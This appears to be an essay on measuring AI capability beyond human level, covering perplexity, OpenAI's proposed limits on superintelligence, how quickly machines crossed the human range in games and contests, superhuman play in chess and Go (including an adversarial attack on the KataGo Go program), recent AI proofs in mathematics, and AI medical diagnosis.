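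A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this mathematically. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions, but only 0.1% on the tenth. The second gives the right answer 55% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the first has the higher loss, 0.79 against 0.66, because a confident mistake adds so much to the loss. In a simpler example from Ivanov, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, even if it were extremely capable.

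Any model's loss also has a floor, because part of it is irreducible error. Even a perfect predictor of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a loss of 0.67 and a perplexity of 1.96. Code is partly unpredictable too, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as whether to call a variable "total" or "sum". Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed about two thirds of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.65, but only a third if it is 0.30.

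Estimates of such floors are uncertain even where researchers have published their data. In 2022 DeepMind trained hundreds of models on a large collection of text and estimated the floor for that text at 1.69. Epoch AI reanalysed the results in 2024 and got 1.82. By DeepMind's formula, its best model, Chinchilla, had a loss of about 1.94. The two estimates therefore differ by about half the distance that DeepMind thought remained between Chinchilla and the floor.

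A model whose loss is near the floor could still have a lot of room to become more intelligent. Most tokens in a text are easy or arbitrary, and only a few depend on hard thinking. Suppose that ten tokens in a million can be predicted only by solving a difficult problem, and that a new model learns to solve those problems. If its loss on each of the ten falls from 7 to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.00007, so an extraordinary new ability would hardly change the score. When perplexity stops falling, that is therefore good evidence that models can't get much better at predicting that text, but much weaker evidence that they can't become much more intelligent.

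Human performance is also a poor reference point on this scale. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people compete with language models at predicting the next token. The people did worse than even one of the smallest versions of GPT-3, a model that could barely hold a conversation. By this measure, language models surpassed people years before they could do most of our work. Perplexity can rank similar models, but it can't measure how far any of them is above human level.

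### Limits on superintelligence relative to people

Whether distance above human level can be measured matters for a proposal that OpenAI made on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman wrote with Brockman. Its main principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ" it has.

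OpenAI's proposal gives no number. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

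A rule that developers must stop until they can monitor their models would be a real limit if somebody enforced it. But without a number or an enforcer, a company could decide that it hadn't reached the threshold yet. A loss of 0.70 would be an easy number to choose, since Pachocki has already said what he expects near there, but it doesn't correspond to any particular distance above human level. A number that matches what the proposal says would be much harder to choose.

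In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company by publishing its losses. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, and more repetitive code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic. A shared test would solve that problem, as long as nobody trained on it. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan, unlike either of OpenAI's essays, suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

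Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI down. Among the 19 models he studied, newer models still scored higher than older ones with the same perplexity, by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress came from something other than better text prediction. If the most advanced private models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

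## How wide the human range is and how fast machines crossed it

No agreed scale measures how far a machine is above the best humans. The human range, from a weak performer to the best one, is easier to study because we have examples of both. Its width affects how much warning people would get before machines surpass everyone. Suppose an AI gains one point a year on a test where a weak adult scores 50. If the best human scores 51, the AI goes from worse than nearly everybody to better than everybody in about a year. If the best human scores 90, the same progress takes 40 years, and people spend decades working beside machines that are better than only some of them.

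### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of a narrow human range in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). His scale puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, a little past the mouse and the chimpanzee, and continues a long way beyond them, although in everyday life the two seem to be at opposite ends. He argued that only minor "engine tweaks" separate them, because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chimpanzees have all three parts too. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

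Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains what Yudkowsky's picture would mean for forecasts. Someone who expects AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030 and an average person in 2040 might expect it to match Einstein in 2050. If the human range is narrow enough, AI could match Einstein the day after it matches the average person.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, takes the opposite view. Its article *The range of human intelligence* argues that human performance covers a wide range compared with the range of performance below human level. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times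 as much as the least productive. A forum post, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, adds that on many tasks a typical practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

Shockley also suggested how small differences could have such large effects. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, know when to stop, write well and so on. If there are eight such steps and one scientist is 50% better than another at each, the first will publish about 26 times as much (1.5<sup>8</sup>). Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could therefore both be right, because the same two scientists might differ only a little in ability but enormously in results.

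The width of the human range also depends on the task. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face or follow a conversation, and the differences between adults are small compared with the distance from any of them to a mouse. Chess is a recent invention that people have to learn, so human players range from beginners who move almost at random to the world champion. Slate Star Codex compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft, so a child who wants a calculator has to build one out of blocks. People may be bad at chess and arithmetic because they have to use similarly roundabout methods, and may differ so much because some find better methods than others. The essay gives driving as a counterexample. Driving mostly uses vision and movement, which evolution prepared us for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

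Even if all human brains are nearly alike, engineers might need a long time to get machines from the level of the weakest to that of the strongest. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, describes a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones are broken, and a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. But someone who has just built their first car, which moves at walking pace, is still very far from building a rocket car. Similarly, some people may be less intelligent because they carry more harmful mutations, not because their brains have a simpler design. New mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain.

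### From beginner to champion

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of studies of how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks. The table gives the main results.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays at a rating of about 800 | 2006: Rybka's rating of 2902 passes the best human's, 2851 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956: Arthur Samuel's program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
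| Go | Before 1987: programs play better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998: the game's own computer opponent matches an untrained person | About 2019: AI reaches a high professional level | About 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below an expert | Level with an expert | About 10 |
| Naming what is in a picture | 2012: AlexNet beats the median of five untrained people | 2015: a later network beats a trained person | 3 |

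Many of these end points are uncertain. The chess study takes the 1957 rating from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. If the finish were Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue in 1997, the crossing would have taken 40 years instead of 49. Grace's study of Go relies on informed guesses for the early programs, because they didn't play in tournaments. In the draughts study, Chinook won the 1994 match only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws, so the result did not show that it was the better player. According to the StarCraft study, the built-in opponent could see things a human player could not.

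The three-year figure for pictures is the least comparable. According to the image study, the untrained people were AI Impacts staff and a few friends, whose median error rate was 19%. The trained person, the better of two annotators, had practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1% wrong. The three years therefore cover the distance from a casual attempt to a moderate amount of practice, while the chess figure runs from a novice to the best player in the world. Machines can also take a long time to cross a short distance. In the study of diabetic eye disease, automated systems began just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it.

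Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the leading program was rated 3558. Draughts had much less room above human level. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and worked out how to play perfectly from the opening position.

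### Mathematics and programming contests

Language models crossed the human range in competition mathematics much faster. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice test for American school students. Random guessing would earn the same score on average. GPT-4 scored 60 on the harder AMC 12. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems spent up to three days on some. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, just enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Five students had perfect scores that year. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei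 and Xiaohongshu had also achieved perfect scores.

Progress in programming was similar. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, was 392 in March 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of human competitors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, which only a couple of hundred people in the world could beat. People still led in some kinds of contest in the summer of 2025. That July the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI system in a ten-hour contest on problems with no perfect answer. In September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11.

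These crossings took about three and a third years in mathematics and two and a half in programming, but the starting dates are debatable. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system built for programming contests, matched a typical Codeforces competitor in early 2022, and counting from then would add a year to the programming figure. A perfect score shows that a machine is at least as good as the best people at that test, but not how much better it is, although AI has since proved famous theorems that no contest would include.

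### Why the later crossings were faster

A fast crossing can mean that the range is narrow or that developers were putting more into the machines. We can partly separate these explanations by measuring the crossing in growth in computing power instead of years. The computer that ran the 1957 chess program executed about 40,000 instructions a second. A desktop computer in 2006 executed several billion, roughly 100,000 times as many. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which tested versions of the chess program Stockfish, attributes 30 to 50% of recent progress in chess to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. If that split held from 1957 to 2006, the total improvement was equivalent to 10 to 17 tenfold increases in computing power.

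Genewein and colleagues estimate about one tenfold increase a year for recent AI, counting better algorithms as well. At that rate, there were a little over three tenfold increases between GPT-4's AMC scores and the perfect Olympiad scores. Chess took about 15 times as many years as competition mathematics but only three to five times as many tenfold increases.

Faster growth in computing therefore explains a large part of the difference. The rest could mean that the human range is narrower in these contests than in chess, but there are other explanations. Language models had been trained on a vast number of worked solutions before they attempted a contest problem, while the early chess programs had only the rules and whatever knowledge their programmers built in. Developers also began to train models heavily on mathematics and code during this period, so the computing devoted to those subjects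 probably grew more than tenfold a year. The short crossing times are good evidence that people may get little warning when a company invests heavily in a task, but weak evidence that human abilities lie close together.

A wide human range would not necessarily be reassuring either. Slate Star Codex considers whether Einstein was as far above an average person as the average person is above a mouse. AI improving at a steady rate would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would have covered an immense distance in a few million years, which would suggest intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design is right. The essay compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

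### Chimpanzees and people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 16 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex, and *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates 8 billion for the chimpanzee's. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that human brains follow the same rules of proportion as other primates' brains and stand out mainly for their number of neurons. Small changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth may account for part of the extra size, according to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. Despite the similarities between the two species' brains, people have been to the moon, while chimpanzees use tools such as sticks to fish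 for termites.

Many people infer that a modest improvement in an AI could likewise produce a vast gain in power. Yudkowsky gives the most careful version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thinks improvements in how the brain processes information mattered more than its size. If size had been enough, evolution could have enlarged an ape's brain much sooner, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

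He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If our ancestors had already thought as well as they needed to, a more efficient brain would have shrunk, doing the same work on less food. Instead, their brains grew as they improved, so extra thinking must still have been worth the increasing energy it used. This is good evidence that greater intelligence kept bringing benefits up to our level, but weaker evidence about levels above ours. Yudkowsky concedes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests no strong recent selection for bigger brains.

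The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would not have had more offspring, so simple changes that would have made its species far better at science could go unused for millions of years. Even in humans, an individual gains little from passing on knowledge, although the group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness. Christiano therefore expects them to find such changes early, while the gains are small, and usefulness to grow fairly smoothly. A forum commenter compared the leap from chimpanzees to humans to that of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and improves unusually quickly, but only because they had not tried to learn it before.

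Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raises two doubts in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. One is that culture may be of little use until a species can copy skills reliably. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. A commenter pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise gradually.

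Ngo's other doubt is that developers can overlook simple changes too. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Training a model to reason at length before answering may be a more recent example. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, which it had trained this way, solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Christiano's reply still considerably weakens the comparison with evolution. A simple change could greatly improve an AI, but he gives a good reason to expect developers to find most such changes sooner than evolution did.

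The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people owe their power mainly to knowledge accumulated over many generations, and only secondarily to what one brain can work out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian outback in 1861. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but could not work out in time how to make it safe to live on, though the Aboriginal people nearby had known how for generations.

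A 2007 experiment by the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues supports part of Henrich's explanation. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration. But the children's brains still had years of growth ahead, so the result does not show that adults reason only as well as chimpanzees.

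If Henrich is right, one person's brain differs from one chimpanzee's far less than the gap between the two species' achievements suggests. Some biological change still had to make human culture possible, but most of humanity's power came later, as knowledge accumulated. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this leap had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned died with it, until people began to pass on much of their knowledge. AI developers don't face this barrier, because a model's training already includes a large part of what people have written down.

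Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and doubted that people had already gained all they could from sharing knowledge. We pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing, so we may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. He also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit. Language models start with much of human culture, so they can't gain it a second time. But they could add to it much faster than we do if thousands of copies shared everything they discovered.

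## How far machines have gone beyond the best humans

Machines passed the best people at some tasks long ago, and how far they went afterwards is good evidence of how much room there was above human ability. The comparison is easiest in board games, because a program can play a champion and the result is clear. In draughts we know the upper limit exactly, so we can see how close the best people were to it.

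### Draughts

Draughts has about 500 billion billion possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta kept dozens of computers working on it almost continuously from 1989. They worked backwards from the end of the game until they knew the result of perfect play from every position with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play they needed reached positions they had already solved. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced the result, a program that never loses. Schaeffer told Grayson (2007) that no living person could beat it, though someone who played perfectly could draw.

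The best human, Marion Tinsley, was not far from doing that. He lost fewer than ten serious games in more than 40 years, and in 1992 he beat an earlier version of the program by four wins to two, with 33 draws (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). A perfect opponent would probably have drawn with him most of the time, so there was very little room to get better results than his. There was more room to improve on human knowledge of the game. According to Grayson, draughts masters believed for 97 years that White always won from a certain position, and Schaeffer's program proved them wrong in less than a second.

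### Chess

Chess programs are much further above us. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that runs matches between programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792, the highest on its list for fast games. The best human players are rated about 2800, and on the Elo scale a gap of nearly 1,000 points means odds of roughly 300 to 1 in the program's favor.

We shouldn't take that figure literally. The leading programs almost never play rated games against people, so their ratings are only loosely tied to human ones. In February CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on its separate list for Fischer Random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Other testers found Stockfish 18 only a few points stronger than Stockfish 17 at ordinary chess, so most of the extra 311 points must come from the different game and opponents.

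Handicap games are more direct evidence. Leela's developers trained a version of the chess program to start without one of its knights, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. A missing knight would nearly always decide a game between two equal grandmasters.

Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Chess has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> possible positions, and computers have solved only those with seven or fewer pieces, plus some with eight. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a perfect player would beat Stockfish only in games where Stockfish made a losing mistake, and would draw the rest. If Stockfish made such a mistake in one game in 20, the perfect player would score 52.5%, a lead of only 17 rating points. If it did so in one game in five, the lead would be 70 points.

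Matches between programs suggest that such mistakes are uncommon. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* (2026), a January version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other leading programs, losing 5% and drawing 62%. The top programs draw so often from ordinary openings that many testers now start games from lopsided positions to produce fewer draws. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because programs that learned in similar ways may overlook the same mistakes. A perfect player could also choose, among the moves that keep the draw, those most likely to lead its opponent into a mistake. Still, Stockfish seems to have already made much of the improvement that a rating can measure.

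### Go

In Go, a weaker player may put extra stones on the board before the game starts, so the gap between two players can be measured in stones. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, lost to Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, despite starting with two extra stones. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, played three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won one and lost one with two extra stones, and lost the one played on equal terms.

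Professional Go players used to guess that they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player, or four if their lives depended on it. If that guess was right, the programs of 2018 had already covered at least half the distance from the best humans to perfect play. But the professionals made it before they had met any player much better than themselves, and nobody can check it because Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. We do know that there was plenty of room just above the best human. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, had won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol.

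### A trick that beats superhuman programs

The same programs have a weakness that a good amateur can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its best method was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. A co-author who plays Go well learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

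The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats champions, but it is otherwise a poor player, and ordinary amateurs can beat it. No single list of ratings can predict all of these results.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version with the same general method. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. Another attacker, which drew KataGo into a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions a move. The paper also describes a different attack that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

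The original attack had won far more often than this, so the repairs did help. People also needed a program to search for the weakness and did not discover it by playing. A human champion who lost to such a trick would probably see through it after a game or two, whereas KataGo doesn't learn between games. KataGo is far better than any person at nearly all the Go that people play, but it is worse than a competent amateur in one kind of position, and its rating doesn't show this weakness.

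### Three theorems

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mathematics has no rating list, so how long good mathematicians had tried to solve a problem before a machine solved it is the nearest thing we have to a measure of how far machines have gone beyond them.

One was the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can travel inwards and become very tall near the centre. Sogge conjectured that such peaks are brief, so the wave is much less peaked on average over a stretch of time than at its worst moment. By 2025 mathematicians had settled the conjecture only in two dimensions. In October OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the company published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

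*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) explains the method to specialists. One of the specialists' main techniques splits a wave into narrow beams and works up from small scales to large ones. Each step uses an inequality that can lose some information about how the beams cancel one another. The new proof keeps the cancellation by adding the pieces before squaring them. It then controls the total with the quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation, a tool these specialists seldom use. Wang also found that the mathematician Denis Serre had already combined the same three ingredients in a simpler setting, though not to study this problem.

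The result also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. In November, *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (2026) used more traditional methods to recover part of the conjecture, for one special class of sets in five or more dimensions. The older methods still prove only part of it, which suggests that the new method mattered, and not just patience with the old ones.

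The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof he found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the proof was 17,374,215 lines of Lean and came with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Independent checkers certified the proof the next day.

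The invariant subspace problem is whether every suitably well-behaved rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller flat piece of the space within itself. On 2 December Anthropic published a rule, found by Claude, that keeps no such piece within itself. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, "Five pages against a century of research"). Mathematicians already had examples in more general spaces, so it mattered which kind of space the machine-checked statement described. Go Check Yourself confirmed in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that it was the unsolved kind, and ran the proof through three separate checkers.

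### More search, or a different kind of thinking

Expert-level work on an enormous scale could explain much of this. In September OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the motion of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The effort began on 1 September, and the solution was in the news by the 8th. Ten thousand agents running for a week do about 190 years of work even if each is no faster than a person, and few problems in mathematics have had that much expert attention.

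The content of some proofs also fits this explanation. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists worked through the argument. Many had expected any such proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). When an earlier AI result came out in May, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described machines as searching the literature for rare cases where people had missed a fairly simple approach. The mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that such cases would not be rare, and he seems to have been right.

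Search without a new idea can also stall. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation with two unknowns, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. The record was 29 at the start of 2026. People using AI have since reached 32 by searching about 10<sup>19</sup> curves with a method that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human or machine has shown any sign of a way to reach arbitrarily high ranks.

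The strongest evidence that machines have gone far beyond the best humans is a faster way to multiply large numbers. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and most specialists believed that no method could be faster. In October, OpenAI's model found one. It saves far less than one step for any number that anyone will ever multiply. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers it a far larger theoretical advance than his own, and writes that a machine now exists that solves hard mathematical problems far better than any person. Still, the new method builds directly on the 2021 one, and people may have missed it partly because they saw no reason to look.

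Combining known ideas can be as much of an achievement as inventing new ones. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Good mathematicians spend much of their careers looking for such connections. The proofs that people have unpacked so far could come from a mind that takes expert-sized steps but has read nearly everything and never gets tired. No human is like that, so the results are well beyond what any one person can do, but they don't establish that any single step was. The Riemann proof may be different, since Williams reports that nobody can tell yet whether it contains new ideas. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without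 AI, and if it is correct, a human has proved the hypothesis too.

### The Fourier transform

For some problems we can ask how far a method is from the best possible one, and a result from November gives an unusually exact answer for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. It is used in mobile phones, medical scanners and music files. If a signal has N samples, the obvious method takes about N² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N steps, where log N is the number of times you can halve N before reaching one. For 60 years nobody knew whether the factor of log N was necessary.

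Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the standard way to count the steps. A calculation starts with the samples. Each step takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by any constant, and adds the results. The cost is the number of such steps. OpenAI proved two things about this model:

- Some method needs only about N × √(log N) steps, give or take an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of the logarithm.
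- No method can need fewer than a fixed multiple of N × √(log N).

For about a million samples (N = 2<sup>20</sup>), log N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constants, the counts are as follows.

| Method or bound | Formula | Steps for N = 2<sup>20</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious method | N² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | N log N | 21 million |
| Best possible (2026) | N √(log N) | 4.7 million |
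| Bare minimum, since every sample matters | N | 1 million |

The proof of the first part uses a method that processes many signals together. A fairly simple polynomial predicts almost every number in the answer, and the method corrects the few exceptions separately. The proof of the second part shows that any shorter calculation would give a compressed form of the transform, made of a simple table plus a few corrections, and that no such form exists. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern had proved that N log N steps were necessary if none of the constants was larger than one, but researchers had only assumed that the old limit held without that restriction.

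The assumed limit was wrong, but the true limit is close to it. Cooley and Tukey made the calculation about 50,000 times shorter at this size, and in this model no method can ever improve on theirs by more than a factor of about 4.5. That factor grows very slowly with the length of the signal, reaching only about nine at 2<sup>80</sup> samples. In practice there may be no gain at all, because the model ignores the time a computer spends moving data, and the constants in the new method may be huge. In *What AI math is like*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) notes that most of the recent AI algorithms are "galactic", meaning that they would help only at sizes nobody will ever use.

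Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, by contrast had less room for improvement than expected, and people had already achieved most of what was possible. Many experts had hoped that two n-by-n tables could be multiplied in about n² steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4. The best exponent that people had reached was about 2.37. For n = 1,000, again ignoring constants, the best human method takes 13 million steps, the best possible method takes 5.6 million, and the method people had hoped for would take one million.

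In both cases the machine's lead over people was much larger in the proof than in the method. In his post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous question in his field. There can be little room to improve at a task but a great deal of room to improve at finding its limit.

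### Diagnosing patients

In medicine, how far a machine is ahead depends a lot on which people we compare it with. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist doctors. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors, who could use reference materials, 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The AI therefore made about a quarter as many mistakes as the doctors on the hard cases and fewer than half as many on the typical ones.

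Reference materials may matter a good deal. When Microsoft ran an earlier version of the test in 2025, doctors who had to work without them solved only about 20% of the journal's cases, though other differences between the two studies could also explain the change.

These are large leads over a competent generalist but not over the best humans, because the journal could publish the cases only after doctors had solved them, often in teams of specialists with far more time. The highest achievable accuracy on the hard cases is also close to 100%, because the journal selected cases with known answers. Many real patients never get a firm diagnosis, and for some, the available tests may not provide enough information for any doctor or machine to reach one.

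### Whether people can follow what machines find

If machines went beyond us only by thinking faster or searching more, people should be able to learn from what the machines find, and in chess they can to some extent. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, for patterns that guided its play but did not appear in human games. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas, and all four did better on the new ones.

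Four people are a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. More importantly, the researchers kept only patterns that they had managed to teach to another program, which would have removed most of the patterns people could never learn. So the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's patterns, but it can't show how much they could never learn.

Larger-scale evidence comes from Go, where Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play barely changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players also began to try more moves that nobody had played before. They probably memorised some of the better moves, especially in openings, where they can copy a program's choices, but the new moves they found for themselves improved too.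 Even after this improvement, professionals could not match the programs.

Some perfect play makes no sense to anyone. The computer tables for chess endings with seven pieces include a position in which the winner needs 549 moves to force checkmate. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a simpler ending, which computers had solved earlier, that a grandmaster would handle it no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. We can verify that each move in the 549-move win is correct, but nobody has found a plan behind the moves that a person could remember and use. There may be no such plan, in which case the machine only has a longer list of moves than we do and doesn't understand anything that we don't.

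People have understood some of the recent proofs much better than others. In November a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain on most inputs to yes-or-no questions. The system found the proof on the third day of its run, and Aaronson reported that month that human experts had gone through it and understood it. Wang's account of local smoothing is a similar success, although he used ChatGPT and Claude to help prepare it.

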